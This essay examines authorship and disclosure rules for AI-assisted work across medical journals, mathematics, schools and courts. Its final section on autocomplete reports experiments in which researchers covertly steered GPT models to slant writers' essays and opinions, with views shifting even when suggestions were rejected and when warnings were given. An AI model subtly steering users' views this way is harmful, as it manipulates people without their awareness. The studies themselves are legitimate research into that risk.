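Premise 1 is a decision about what authorship is for, and journals already make exceptions to it. They publish papers by researchers who died before publication, because surviving colleagues can answer questions. This suggests a weaker requirement, that every paper needs at least one author who can answer for all of it. Under that rule, a journal could list a model as an author alongside an accountable human. The best argument against this is that the human could then blame the model for its share of the work. ICMJE expects authors to know who is responsible for each part, and nobody would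 be responsible for the model's part.

Journals have a good reason to keep AI off the list of authors, because it cannot answer for errors, but it may still contribute as much as an author would. A model that proposes the hypothesis, analyses the data and drafts the text has done everything in conditions 1 and 2. A researcher who typed a single prompt, checked the result carefully and submitted it meets conditions 2, 3 and 4, but it is hard to see what she contributed under condition 1. On a strict reading, that paper has no author. ICMJE makes humans responsible for any material that involved AI, but does not explain who deserves the credit.

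The same gap appeared in a recent Danish argument. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television that he had not written his own autobiography, because he had used AI while writing it. Bjerre (2026) replies in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that an author is the person who can answer for a text, even if that person is not its only origin. They may both be right, since Stampe was talking about who did the work and Bjerre about who answers for it. Medical journals expect the same person to do the work and answer for it.

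### What medical journals ask authors to declare

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. The part for authors, *Use of AI by Authors*, tells journals to ask at submission whether authors used AI in producing the work. Authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the manuscript. In the manuscript, they should describe help with writing in the acknowledgments, and help with collecting data, analysing it or making figures in the methods.

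Authors must also review and edit what the AI produced and be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-generated text and images. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

ICMJE's duty to disclose AI use has no minimum, so read literally it covers a chatbot that fixed the commas. If a model suggested the hypothesis, the author should presumably mention it in the cover letter, but a hypothesis is neither writing assistance nor data analysis, and ICMJE does not name a section of the paper for disclosing it.

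Failing to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", and may require corrective action. ICMJE does not list the circumstances, and refers editors to its general rules on corrections and misconduct. Presumably an author who forgot to mention a translation tool would need to publish a correction at most, whereas one who hid that a model had run the analysis would have misled readers about where the results came from. Either omission is a breach, even if every sentence in the paper is true. Under Rule 11, by contrast, an American lawyer whose brief is sound faces no sanction for not disclosing AI use, unless a local rule required her to disclose it.

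### One manuscript under six policies

Suppose a health researcher asks a model why hospitals rarely report faulty equipment. The model suggests that the staff who notice a fault are often the ones who would get the blame if they reported it. She finds this convincing, does the reading, and writes an article defending it in her own words. She then asks the model to polish every paragraph for clarity. Leaving aside which subjects each journal publishes, what would she have to declare?

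Under ICMJE's rules she must declare both uses. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* is just as broad and explicitly includes language editing. But disclosure might not be enough for the Royal Society, because under its policy AI "must not replace key researcher tasks such as producing scientific insights". She could reply that the insight became hers when she tested it against the evidence, and editors would have to decide whether that is so. They may ask for her prompts and the model's replies, and may reject the article if she cannot supply them. If the Royal Society learns of the use only after publication, it may retract the article.

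The *Journal of University Teaching and Learning Practice* adopted an equally demanding policy in February. In *Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Crawford, Purvis and colleagues (2026) require disclosure of spellcheckers that use machine learning, and exempt only simple tools such as a spellchecker with a fixed dictionary. They forbid using AI to draft the central argument. The researcher drafted hers herself, but they also object to ideas that come solely from a tool, because readers cannot trace them to an author's expertise and assumptions. They accept help with organising early ideas, and Crawford has declared such help from ChatGPT in his own work. The researcher's article falls somewhere between these two cases.

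The largest commercial publishers are more relaxed about polishing. Xexéo (2026) explains in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that Springer Nature separates AI-assisted copy editing from what it calls generative editorial work. Its authors need not declare the copy editing, even if it changes some wording. Elsevier exempts only basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, so authors who use AI to make their sentences more readable must declare it.

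The Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* requires authors to disclose any use of generative AI that "significantly affected the substance, originality, or reliability of the submission". Authors judge which uses qualify, with the help of examples. The journal expects disclosure if AI generated theses, arguments or counterarguments, drafted large sections, or carried out empirical analysis. It does not expect disclosure for minor copy editing, broad background research or help in finding sources. If the journal publishes the article, a footnote discloses the significant uses.

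| Policy | Must she declare the suggested thesis? | Must she declare the polishing? |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Yes | Yes |
| Royal Society | Yes, and editors may not allow it | Yes |
| Crawford and colleagues | Yes, and editors may not allow it | Yes |
| Elsevier | Probably | Yes, because it went beyond basic checks |
| Springer Nature | Yes, because it is not copy editing | No |
| Stanford Law Review | Yes | No, if it was minor |

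The policies differ on the polishing, which probably changed the researcher's article less than the thesis did. Most require her to declare the thesis, but they differ on whether she may use it at all. One journal could therefore accept the article with a footnote while another refuses it.

The any-use rules may also hide the important part of what AI contributed. She might comply by writing that AI assisted with the preparation of the manuscript. Xexéo calls this kind of statement "often true but weak" because it does not reveal whether AI shaped the argument or checked the grammar. Xexéo notes that the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society asks authors to identify the sections that contain AI-generated content and the level of use. Even that disclosure would leave out AI's contribution to the thesis, because she wrote the sections herself.

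Of the six, the Stanford test comes closest to tracking influence, and its list of examples spares authors from estimating an effect from scratch. It works well for this researcher because she remembers when the model supplied the idea. It would work less well if she had started with a hunch and discussed it with the model for an hour, because people are poor judges of how much advice has changed their minds. The exemption for finding sources is also generous, because a scholar's reading list can shape a thesis, just as the prompts in the New Haven case helped determine what the expert read.

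### Who signs a proof that a machine found?

In mathematics, deciding who deserves credit has become urgent because AI can now produce an entire paper with very little human work. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) describes three competing practices. OpenAI signs its papers as a company. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

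The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, sets out to protect values including the principle that results belong to specific authors, who take credit for discovering them and responsibility for their correctness. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the declaration's advice to individual researchers, which includes disclosing tools, retaining responsibility for correctness and affirming "the humanity of authorship". The principle works when a mathematician uses AI to help with her own proof. But if the model found the proof from one prompt, a human who took credit for the discovery would be exaggerating, and if nobody takes credit, the principle no longer identifies who is responsible.

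Anthropic's practice is the most candid about who did the work, but it is open to ICMJE's objection. Claude cannot be held responsible for a false theorem, so a reader who found one would have to complain to Anthropic.

*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a compromise from February, when four theoretical physicists listed Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Weil can answer questions about the paper and the model cannot, but the model made the contribution that earned the authorship. ICMJE's conditions require the same person to make the contribution and answer the questions.

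OpenAI's approach also conflicts with many journals' rules. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, which requires every author to be an identifiable human and bans collective authorship. ICMJE accepts a group name only if the paper identifies the members who take credit and responsibility.

In a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow accepts OpenAI as an author when it uses a model that nobody else has. Once the company releases the model, Fortnow treats it as a tool, and a researcher who uses it to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, need only disclose its role. This rule makes more sense for accountability than for credit. The model's contribution would be the same the day before its release and the day after, but while the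 model is private, only the company can rerun the model or explain how it reached a result.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI attached a notice to each explaining the gap, and revised 14 others. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny, would correct errors promptly and would withdraw any paper it could not repair, according to 金融界's Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026).

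The company's correction was quicker than many human authors manage. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of publishing news, reports that three editors of an education journal signed an editorial in May that contained several non-existent references. Their publisher asked them to account for the references, found that their replies did not address the problem, and retracted the editorial in November. So a company can correct the record at least as well as named scholars can.

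It is less clear that a company can bear the blame. Three withdrawals would embarrass a mathematician with ten papers, but they are 0.4% of OpenAI's release, and no individual's career depends on any of them. The spokesperson described the work as an iterative process, like that of other research manuscripts. Authors do often revise preprints, but a mathematician who posts one has normally checked it first and risks her reputation on it. Outsiders will do much of the checking of OpenAI's papers. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expects more errors to emerge, and a group of professional mathematicians calling itself the Human Mathematics Association (人类数学协会) complained, according to 金融界, that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that even the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning,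 not the completion".

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer verify the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). If the code passes, nobody needs to vouch for the logic. But translating between code and the mathematics people read is difficult, according to the Leiden Declaration, so somebody still has to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one stated in the paper.

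One solution would be to let the company sign each paper if it names a person who has read it and will answer questions about it. England's solicitors' regulator took a similar approach with Garfield Law. Naming a reader for each of 722 papers would have slowed OpenAI down, but much of the checking would have happened before publication.

Some mathematicians want credit to matter less. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to abandon its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to judge job candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether humans or AI make the discoveries. If they are right, the dispute over whose name comes first may fade, but readers will still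 need to know whom to contact about an error.

### Declaring only what affects reproducibility

Avi Staiman argues in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* that publishers should stop asking how authors used AI and ask whether others can trust and reproduce the work. He writes that editors lack both the time and the expertise to evaluate prompt logs, and that vague demands encourage authors to hide what they did. Staiman runs a company that helps researchers who speak English as an additional language to publish, so he knows the burden on them well and has a commercial interest in light rules for language help.

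He proposes a short form on which authors tick the kinds of task they used AI for. They would have to explain more when AI affected the data, statistics, code or methods, but would not have to declare using it to brainstorm, draft text, edit or translate. Every author would sign a statement taking full responsibility for the data, analyses and interpretations. Journals would punish bad results, such as invented data, but not undeclared help with the prose.

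Much of this is sensible for experimental work. Readers of a drug trial need to know how a model cleaned the data far more than who polished the introduction. Some journals already require extra detail about analysis. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine journal of head and neck surgery, requires authors who used AI for analysis, reporting results or coding to describe this in the abstract and methods, and to supply the full prompt, the time of the query and the version of the tool. Even with these details, readers may not be able to reproduce the analysis, because a model's output can change from one run to the next.

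The health researcher's case shows the proposal's main weakness. AI supplied her central idea and reworked her sentences, but she would declare nothing, because Staiman's table exempts both brainstorming and polishing. He reasons that ideas do not affect reproducibility, and that responsibility lies in the final design and execution. That is persuasive when an experiment will test the idea, but a law review article has no experiment to repeat, and readers rely on it partly as evidence of what an informed person concluded after studying the problem.

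In exempting help with prose, he also assumes that such help does not affect the evidence. Retraction Watch describes a paper that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted because its references did not exist. The author, a high school student, had used generative AI to identify and understand sources and had not verified them. Staiman's form would make declaring such help optional. In a discussion below his article, he recalls asking AI to format a paper and catching a fake reference that it had added. An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, also reported by Retraction Watch, found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

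Staiman expects the complaint that a rule based on responsibility "lacks teeth". He answers that journals can still correct or retract papers when authors fail in their basic duties. This works for fake references, which anyone can look up. But like the lawyer's signature, it does little about a slanted argument with no detectable error. The proposed statement also has authors confirm that AI "did not replace my judgment in analytical decisions". Many would sign it sincerely without being able to tell whether it was true.

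David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini propose a middle course, which Xexéo summarises. Disclosure is mandatory, optional or unnecessary depending on whether the AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. Relevance is broader than reproducibility, so it could cover help with a thesis as well as with a statistical test, though authors would again have to judge significance for themselves.

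Mathematics is an awkward case for Staiman, because anyone with enough training can check a proof regardless of how its author found it. If reproducibility were the only test, mathematicians would have little to declare. Hendrik De Bie (2026) disagrees in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*. He describes opening every new paper in two fields during one week in September to look for AI statements, and writing to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly.

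Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of AI use, and opens the essay with his own. He used a model to find examples of earlier computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, check facts, help with the bibliography and find words when he knew only the definition. He wrote all the text himself. Neither Staiman's form nor the Stanford policy would have required him to disclose most of this, but his statement is only a few lines long, and readers can learn from it which of his examples and precedents a model may have helped to choose.

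## Classrooms: what a piece of student work is meant to show

A history teacher who sets an essay on the French Revolution wants evidence of what the student knows and can do, not another account of the Revolution. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026), a blog essay about AI and academic writing, separates texts that are products from texts that are a means to something else. Coursework is nearly always the second kind.

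For this reason, the courts' arrangement for lawyers does not work in a classroom. A student could hand in an essay that a model wrote, check every fact in it, and accept full responsibility for any errors. The teacher would then know who was responsible for errors, but not whether the student could have written the essay. Students are like the witnesses who must give evidence in their own words.

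Scholars are in a different position from students. Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) disclose that they used ChatGPT to create and revise text in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, a paper about AI in coursework. This doesn't weaken their argument, because people don't read the paper to find out how well they write.

Whether an edit matters also depends on the purpose of the task. Suppose a student who is still learning English writes, "The crowd was angry because bread have become too expensive," and a model changes "have" to "had". In a history essay, the sentence still shows that she knows why the crowd was angry. In an English test, the correction hides the kind of mistake the test was meant to find. The model changed only one word in both cases, so the size of an edit doesn't determine whether the work still shows what the teacher wanted to assess.

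Perkins and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. In a writing course, a lecturer wants to judge students' control of grammar and sentence structure, so the students write by hand under supervision, without Grammarly, a program that corrects and generates prose. In a science course, students who have done an experiment and collected the data may use Grammarly when writing up the results.

### Five levels of permitted help

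These examples illustrate two levels of the AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh published in 2023 and revised in 2024. A teacher chooses a level for each task and tells the students what it permits. Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, counts more than 30 translations of the revised scale, and explains that he and his colleagues chose to publish a commentary on its misuse instead of a third version. Perkins, Furze and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale*, define the current levels as follows:

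1. No AI. Students work without AI in a controlled environment, as in the handwritten test.
2. AI Planning. Students may use AI for brainstorming, outlining and initial research, but the work they submit should show how they developed the ideas themselves.
3. AI Collaboration. AI may help with ideas, drafting, feedback and refinement, and students must critically evaluate and change what it gives them.
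4. Full AI. Students may use AI for any part of the task, and the teacher looks at how well they direct it.
5. AI Exploration. Students and teachers design the task together and use AI to attempt something new in their field.

Perkins and colleagues' Level 2 example is a film course in which students plan a documentary, with the storyboard worth 25% of the grade and the film 75%. The course leader allows AI for the storyboard because she can still judge whether students know how to plan a sequence of shots. In the Level 4 example, third-year computing students use AI coding tools and are marked on both their solutions and their use of the tools. In the Level 5 example, a group of dance students builds a system that comments on a performer's posture.

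The main change from the original scale is at Level 3, which used to cover only editing. Students could use AI to make their own work clearer but not to create anything new, and they had to attach the unedited version. Perkins and his colleagues dropped that requirement because teachers could not reliably verify that the attached version was free of AI. They also decided that nobody could limit students to surface improvements, so they extended Level 3 to drafting. Flinders University's *AI Assessment Scale*, an Australian adaptation of the original scale, still has a separate level for editing, where students include the AI-free version and their prompts in an appendix.

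### More help, or more influence?

Oxford Brookes University in England uses a simpler scheme with three categories, like the colours of a traffic light. Its *Using AI in assignments* describes use as appropriate when the student "is still the author of the assignment" and inappropriate when the student no longer is. Practices in between are "at risk".

| Kind of help | Original scale | Current scale | Oxford Brookes |
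|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Level 2 | Level 2 | Appropriate |
| Feedback | Level 2, as ideas for improving the work | Level 3 | No entry, though checking before submission is appropriate |
| Editing | Level 3 | Level 3 | Appropriate for spelling and proofreading, at risk if AI rewrites the work at the end |
| Drafting | Level 4 | Level 3 with changes by the student, Level 4 without limits | At risk for a part, inappropriate for the whole with little or no change |

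The schemes broadly agree that planning is the lightest help and drafting the heaviest. This order reflects how much of the final wording comes from AI, not how much AI shaped the work. A student who asks a model why the Roman Republic collapsed, takes its three causes and its outline, and writes every sentence herself needs only Level 2. A student who works out his own explanation and asks the model to fix his grammar needs Level 3, although the model supplied the first student's argument and none of his.

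Level 2 has a partial safeguard, because the student is supposed to show how she developed the ideas. The scale's designers say that no level is better than another, and to make this clear they dropped the original red, amber and green and drew a circular version. But the numbers still go up as the permissions widen, and a student whose teacher sets Level 2 may take her thesis from a model but may not use the model to correct her punctuation.

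The University of Kentucky's *Student GAI Use Scale* (2025) starts from the student's role instead. A student at Level 0 is "Sole Author", and one at Level 1 is "Primary Creator", who may use AI in limited ways but must generate all the core ideas, prose and structure. The Roman history student would not meet that requirement. Kentucky's order makes more sense for a history essay, where the teacher mainly wants to judge the argument. It would be less useful in a language course, where a student could take her ideas from anywhere and still show that she can write.

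Oxford Brookes allows for such differences by forbidding AI wherever an assignment's instructions rule it out. But its categories combine several tests. It treats help with spelling as appropriate and undeclared use of AI as deceptive, so a student who corrects her spelling with AI and doesn't declare it seems to fall into both categories.

None of these labels records what AI did. Xexéo points out that the AI Assessment Scale covers what students may do and was never meant to describe how a particular text was written. A Level 3 essay may contain a few verbs corrected by AI, or whole paragraphs of AI prose that the student has lightly revised.

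### Drafting, feedback and learning

Students also write essays for practice, and the kind of help they get may matter more for that practice than for the finished essay. Psychologists use the term "offloading" for handing mental work to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) discuss evidence that offloading to AI can hinder people from learning new skills and weaken the skills they already have. They stress that the risk depends on how people use AI, and suggest that basic cognitive abilities may be more resilient than particular skills.

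If that is right, we would expect AI drafting to do more harm than AI feedback. A student who asks a model for a paragraph skips the work of finding an argument and putting it into words. If the model only comments that her second paragraph does not support her conclusion, she still has to work out why and repair it. Feedback loses this advantage if it comes with a corrected paragraph she can paste in.

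Perkins and colleagues are more optimistic about drafting. They cite research suggesting that writing with AI can support learning when teachers structure it well. They also borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners progress by doing, with support, what they cannot yet do alone. Teachers normally withdraw that support as the learner improves, but Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that AI stays available, so students and teachers have to take care that it does not replace learning.

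A better essay doesn't show what a student can do alone, because the AI may have improved it. To find out, researchers would need to take the AI away later and compare what the students can do without it. In the meantime, the current scale has a weakness in that Level 3 permits drafting and feedback together. A teacher who wants AI to critique her students' work but not write it has to add that rule herself.

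### How students and teachers draw the line

Corbin, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the line? It's an absurd line*, interviewed 19 students and 12 staff at a large Australian university about acceptable AI use in assessment. They sorted the answers into recurring themes, using a theory of how social groups set boundaries. Both students and staff used the metaphor of drawing a line, which the researchers had not introduced.

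Many students had worked out their own, often complex, rules about what was ethically acceptable, and these rules differed from student to student. Teachers were unsure what was appropriate and found it emotionally draining to explain it to a class. With 31 interviews at one university, the study cannot establish how common these views are, but it shows how two conscientious students could follow different rules on the same assignment.

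*No Clear Line in the Sand* (Weston, Djohari and colleagues), a paper by British academics and undergraduates, describes a focus group whose students used AI to support their learning, structure assignments and manage their time. Oxford Brookes considers help with structure appropriate, but a Kentucky student at Level 1 must create the structure herself.

Corbin and colleagues conclude that universities should stop relying on lists of what is allowed and prohibited. When setting a policy, they should instead consider whether anyone can enforce it, whether it preserves authentic learning, and how it affects the wellbeing of teachers and students. For example, telling students to use AI only for planning an essay they write at home may well encourage learning, but a teacher cannot enforce that rule and will have to read every fluent paragraph with suspicion.

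### Rules that students are free to ignore

In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu address the problem of enforcement by dividing changes to assessment into discursive and structural ones. A discursive change consists only of instructions. Its success depends entirely on students' awareness, understanding and voluntary compliance, according to the definition quoted in Duke Kunshan University's summary. A structural change alters how the task itself works. Telling a class to use AI only for planning is discursive. Having students plan at home with AI and then write the essay in a supervised room is structural, because a student who has a model draft the essay at home still has to write one in the room.

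They argue that most of the well-known frameworks are discursive and create an "enforcement illusion", and single out the traffic light framework. Drivers stop at a red light partly because of the police and the risk of a crash, but nothing similar makes students obey a red label on an assignment sheet.

Liu and his University of Sydney colleague Adam Bridgeman had already proposed an alternative. In their two-lane approach, teachers use secure assessments to confirm what students can do, and accept that students will use AI in all other assessments. Liu and Bridgeman see no "viable middle ground", because a teacher who does not supervise a task cannot control how students do it.

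This argument is hard to fault for work done at home. Perkins and colleagues themselves accept that teachers may not be able to keep AI to the planning stage, and they now say that Level 1 tasks need supervision. An unenforceable limit is also unfair to the students who respect it, because the Roman history student who stops at planning will be marked alongside classmates who let the model write the rest.

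Defenders of the scale reply that critics misunderstand its purpose. Furze says it is not a security tool, and that teachers cannot just show students Level 2 and hope they comply. He wants teachers to choose a level, then redesign the task, the marking criteria and the evidence they collect to fit it. Drexel University's *Hands-on AI Pedagogy Showcase* recommends using the scale to start classroom conversations about which uses of AI suit an assignment's learning goals. Perkins and colleagues add that five levels give students clearer guidance than two lanes.

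The University of Stirling in Scotland introduced the scale for all modules in 2025/26, after a trial in two faculties. On its *AI Assessment Scale* page, the university predicts that the clearer structure will reduce cases of misconduct. Perkins and his colleagues cite their own pilot study at British University Vietnam, in which misconduct fell. That is encouraging, but cases can fall simply because a university now permits uses of AI that it used to punish.

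Mark Bassett, a critic of the scales, rejects this defence. In *Blinded by the (traffic) lights*, Bassett (2026) complains that such frameworks can "endlessly absorb scrutiny without ever being held to a fixed claim". He has a point. If the scale secures nothing, a good mark on a Level 2 essay written at home cannot certify that the student wrote it unaided, and a university should not present it as if it did. Teachers can still use the scale to tell willing students which skills the task should exercise, which is worth doing even if nobody can check whether students follow it.

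Secure assessment has drawbacks too. Carrigan (2026) is partly sympathetic to the structural argument but thinks the change will take so long, with so little money, that public trust in qualifications could collapse first. In *Beyond Scales*, Furze (2026) says he has met schools that cite the two-lane model, which its designers made for universities, to justify more high-stakes exams. He also reports a warning from Sue Sharpe of Deakin University that AI is now part of many assistive technologies. A room without technology may therefore put disabled students at a disadvantage, and those who get an exemption may be accused of gaming the system.

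Supervision may not stay secure for long either. Furze describes a paper on AI glasses and other wearable devices, in which Corbin, Sharpe and Dawson argue that keeping AI out of an exam has always depended on AI use being separate from the student's own thinking and producing behaviour that somebody could notice. Wearable AI weakens both conditions. At a seminar on the future of assessment, Dawson admitted to a "secret worry" that universities will never solve the problem.

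### Three students who went to court

In December 2023, a pupil at Hingham High School in Massachusetts was working with a partner on a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar for an advanced history course. Their teacher said she had told the class to use AI only to brainstorm topics, not for the notes, script or final project. The school's handbook did not mention AI, but it prohibited "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" and copying "the language and thoughts of another author". The pupil had also learned in an English class to credit AI whenever he used it, even to edit a small section.

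Two students pasted text from Grammarly into their script without crediting it. The first and third footnotes cited books that do not exist, the third supposedly by "Jane Doe". The document's revision history showed that one of the students had spent about 52 minutes in it, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. He admitted using Grammarly. The school gave him zeros for the notes and the script, made him start again alone on a new topic, and gave him a Saturday detention. His parents sued to have the detention removed from his record and his course grade raised from a C-plus to a B.

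In November 2024 a federal magistrate judge, Paul Levenson, denied a preliminary injunction in a dispute over a pupil's schoolwork. Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the assignment was plainly meant to give students practice in research and writing and let them demonstrate their skills. Asking a model for a script and passing it off as one's own served no teaching purpose. The teacher had noted that on quality alone the notes would have earned 17 out of 20 and the script 24 out of 30, but the school could give zeros because the work did not show what the pupil could do.

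The parents also argued that copying from AI could not be plagiarism, because AI is not an author. Medical journals agree that AI is not an author, but it doesn't follow that a student may claim its words. Levenson replied that nobody knows for certain who wrote *Beowulf* or the works of Homer, yet students may not pass them off as their own. He added that the school had found two other breaches that did not depend on the word "author".

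The ruling offers schools little guidance on where to draw the line, because the judge had to decide only whether the school had probably violated the Constitution, and the copying was blatant. The order was also preliminary, and Meyer (2024) reported in *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* that the family's lawyer intended to continue the case.

A German case was much closer to the example of the English test. In May 2025 a ninth-grader in Hamburg handed in a reading log, a book summary for English class that pupils could write partly at home. Eleven days later he took a class test on the same book. The Hamburg Administrative Court (2025) records that his teacher noticed clear differences between the two, above all in spelling, syntax and grammar. She gave the test a 4 ("sufficient"), but the log received a 6, the lowest grade in German schools.

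In December the court refused the pupil's request for urgent relief. According to heise online's *Court: ChatGPT in school is deception even without an explicit ban*, the judges held that using tools like ChatGPT for schoolwork without permission can count as an attempt to deceive even if the school's rules don't mention them. A rule about honesty can therefore cover AI without naming it, as the handbook did in Hingham.

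The class test showed the teacher a sample of the pupil's unaided writing, much as a first estimate in experiments on advice shows what a person thinks before being advised. Comparing the test with homework is imperfect, because most pupils write better at home, with more time and a dictionary. But the comparison bears directly on the skill an English teacher wants to assess, and it does not rely on AI detectors, which make mistakes.

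Adelphi University in New York found that Orion Newby had used AI to write an essay, which he denied. According to *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, Adelphi's rules promised him an adviser and a meaningful opportunity to be heard. He got neither, and the administrator who made the original decision also handled his appeal. In Marber (2026), *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Randy Sue Marber, annulled the finding, which Newsday quotes her as calling "without valid basis and devoid of reason", and ordered Adelphi to clear his record.

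CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that Newby proved the essay was his own work, done with help from school tutors. Tutors usually comment on a student's work and leave the student to revise it. The original AI Assessment Scale would have allowed such comments from a chatbot at Level 2, but the current one would allow them only at Level 3.

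## Drafting and autocomplete: how suggested text changes the writer's view

Courts, journals and schools mostly regulate AI-assisted drafting by asking whether the finished work contains AI-written text. That makes sense if a writer who types her own sentences is also giving her own opinion. Autocomplete makes that assumption doubtful, because it suggests what to say while the writer is still deciding. In recent experiments, people who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool ended up closer to the tool's position, including people who had rejected all its suggestions.

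### A writing assistant with a hidden slant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. For the rest, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other. In early trials, the suggestions had switched sides to match writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder of the model's instructions just before the writer's latest sentence.

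A separate panel of 500 people judged the sentences in the finished posts. Compared with people writing alone, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Some of this effect was probably due to laziness. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and accepting a suggestion is quicker than thinking of a sentence. The effect on the posts was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

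After writing, participants answered a survey about social media. Of those who had written alone, 35% said it was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. The assistants shifted survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation and the posts by about half of one, so they affected what people wrote more than the opinions people reported.

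Few writers noticed that the suggestions were slanted. When the suggestions matched the writer's opinion, only 10% of writers said they were not balanced and reasonable. When the suggestions contradicted the writer's opinion, 30% said so, but more than half still found them balanced.

The study did not record participants' opinions before the task, which is a weakness. Jakesch and his colleagues avoided asking because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before the task, and these recollections differed a little depending on which assistant the person had used. A writer who tries to work out what she would have said without AI may therefore be relying on a memory that the AI has already affected.

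### Moved by suggestions they rejected

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues dealt with several of these problems in two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest account of the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another used autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which suggested about 24 words at a time and which the researchers had steered to favour the tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on other subjects, so that participants would be less likely to guess its purpose.

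On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure", people who used the autocomplete tool finished nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. If the average person would otherwise have answered 3 and the AI's position counts as 5, the weight of advice (the share of the distance people moved toward the AI's position) is just under 0.25. That is about the weight people usually give to advice from one another, although people who ask for advice know they have received it.

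Autocomplete also changed people's views more than the list of arguments did, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect. Something about meeting them in the middle of a sentence made them more persuasive.

About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, and the shift appeared among them too. Because these people chose to refuse the suggestions, comparing them with the people who wrote alone loses the benefit of random assignment. The resulting bias likely makes the shift look smaller, though. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who refused everything probably started further from its position than the average participant.

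In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so nobody had to recall their earlier views. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view" and saw a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who saw suggestions shifted from their earlier answers towards the position the suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not.

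### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants before they wrote that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards that they had been. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Williams-Ceci's colleague Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the early warning to help, because similar messages have protected people against misinformation.

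A warning helps only if the writer can find the bias and allow for it. Roughly three-quarters of the participants with AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The bias is hard to see in a suggestion like the one about the Eighth Amendment, a standard argument against the death penalty with no obvious falsehood, because it comes from the absence of arguments for the other side.

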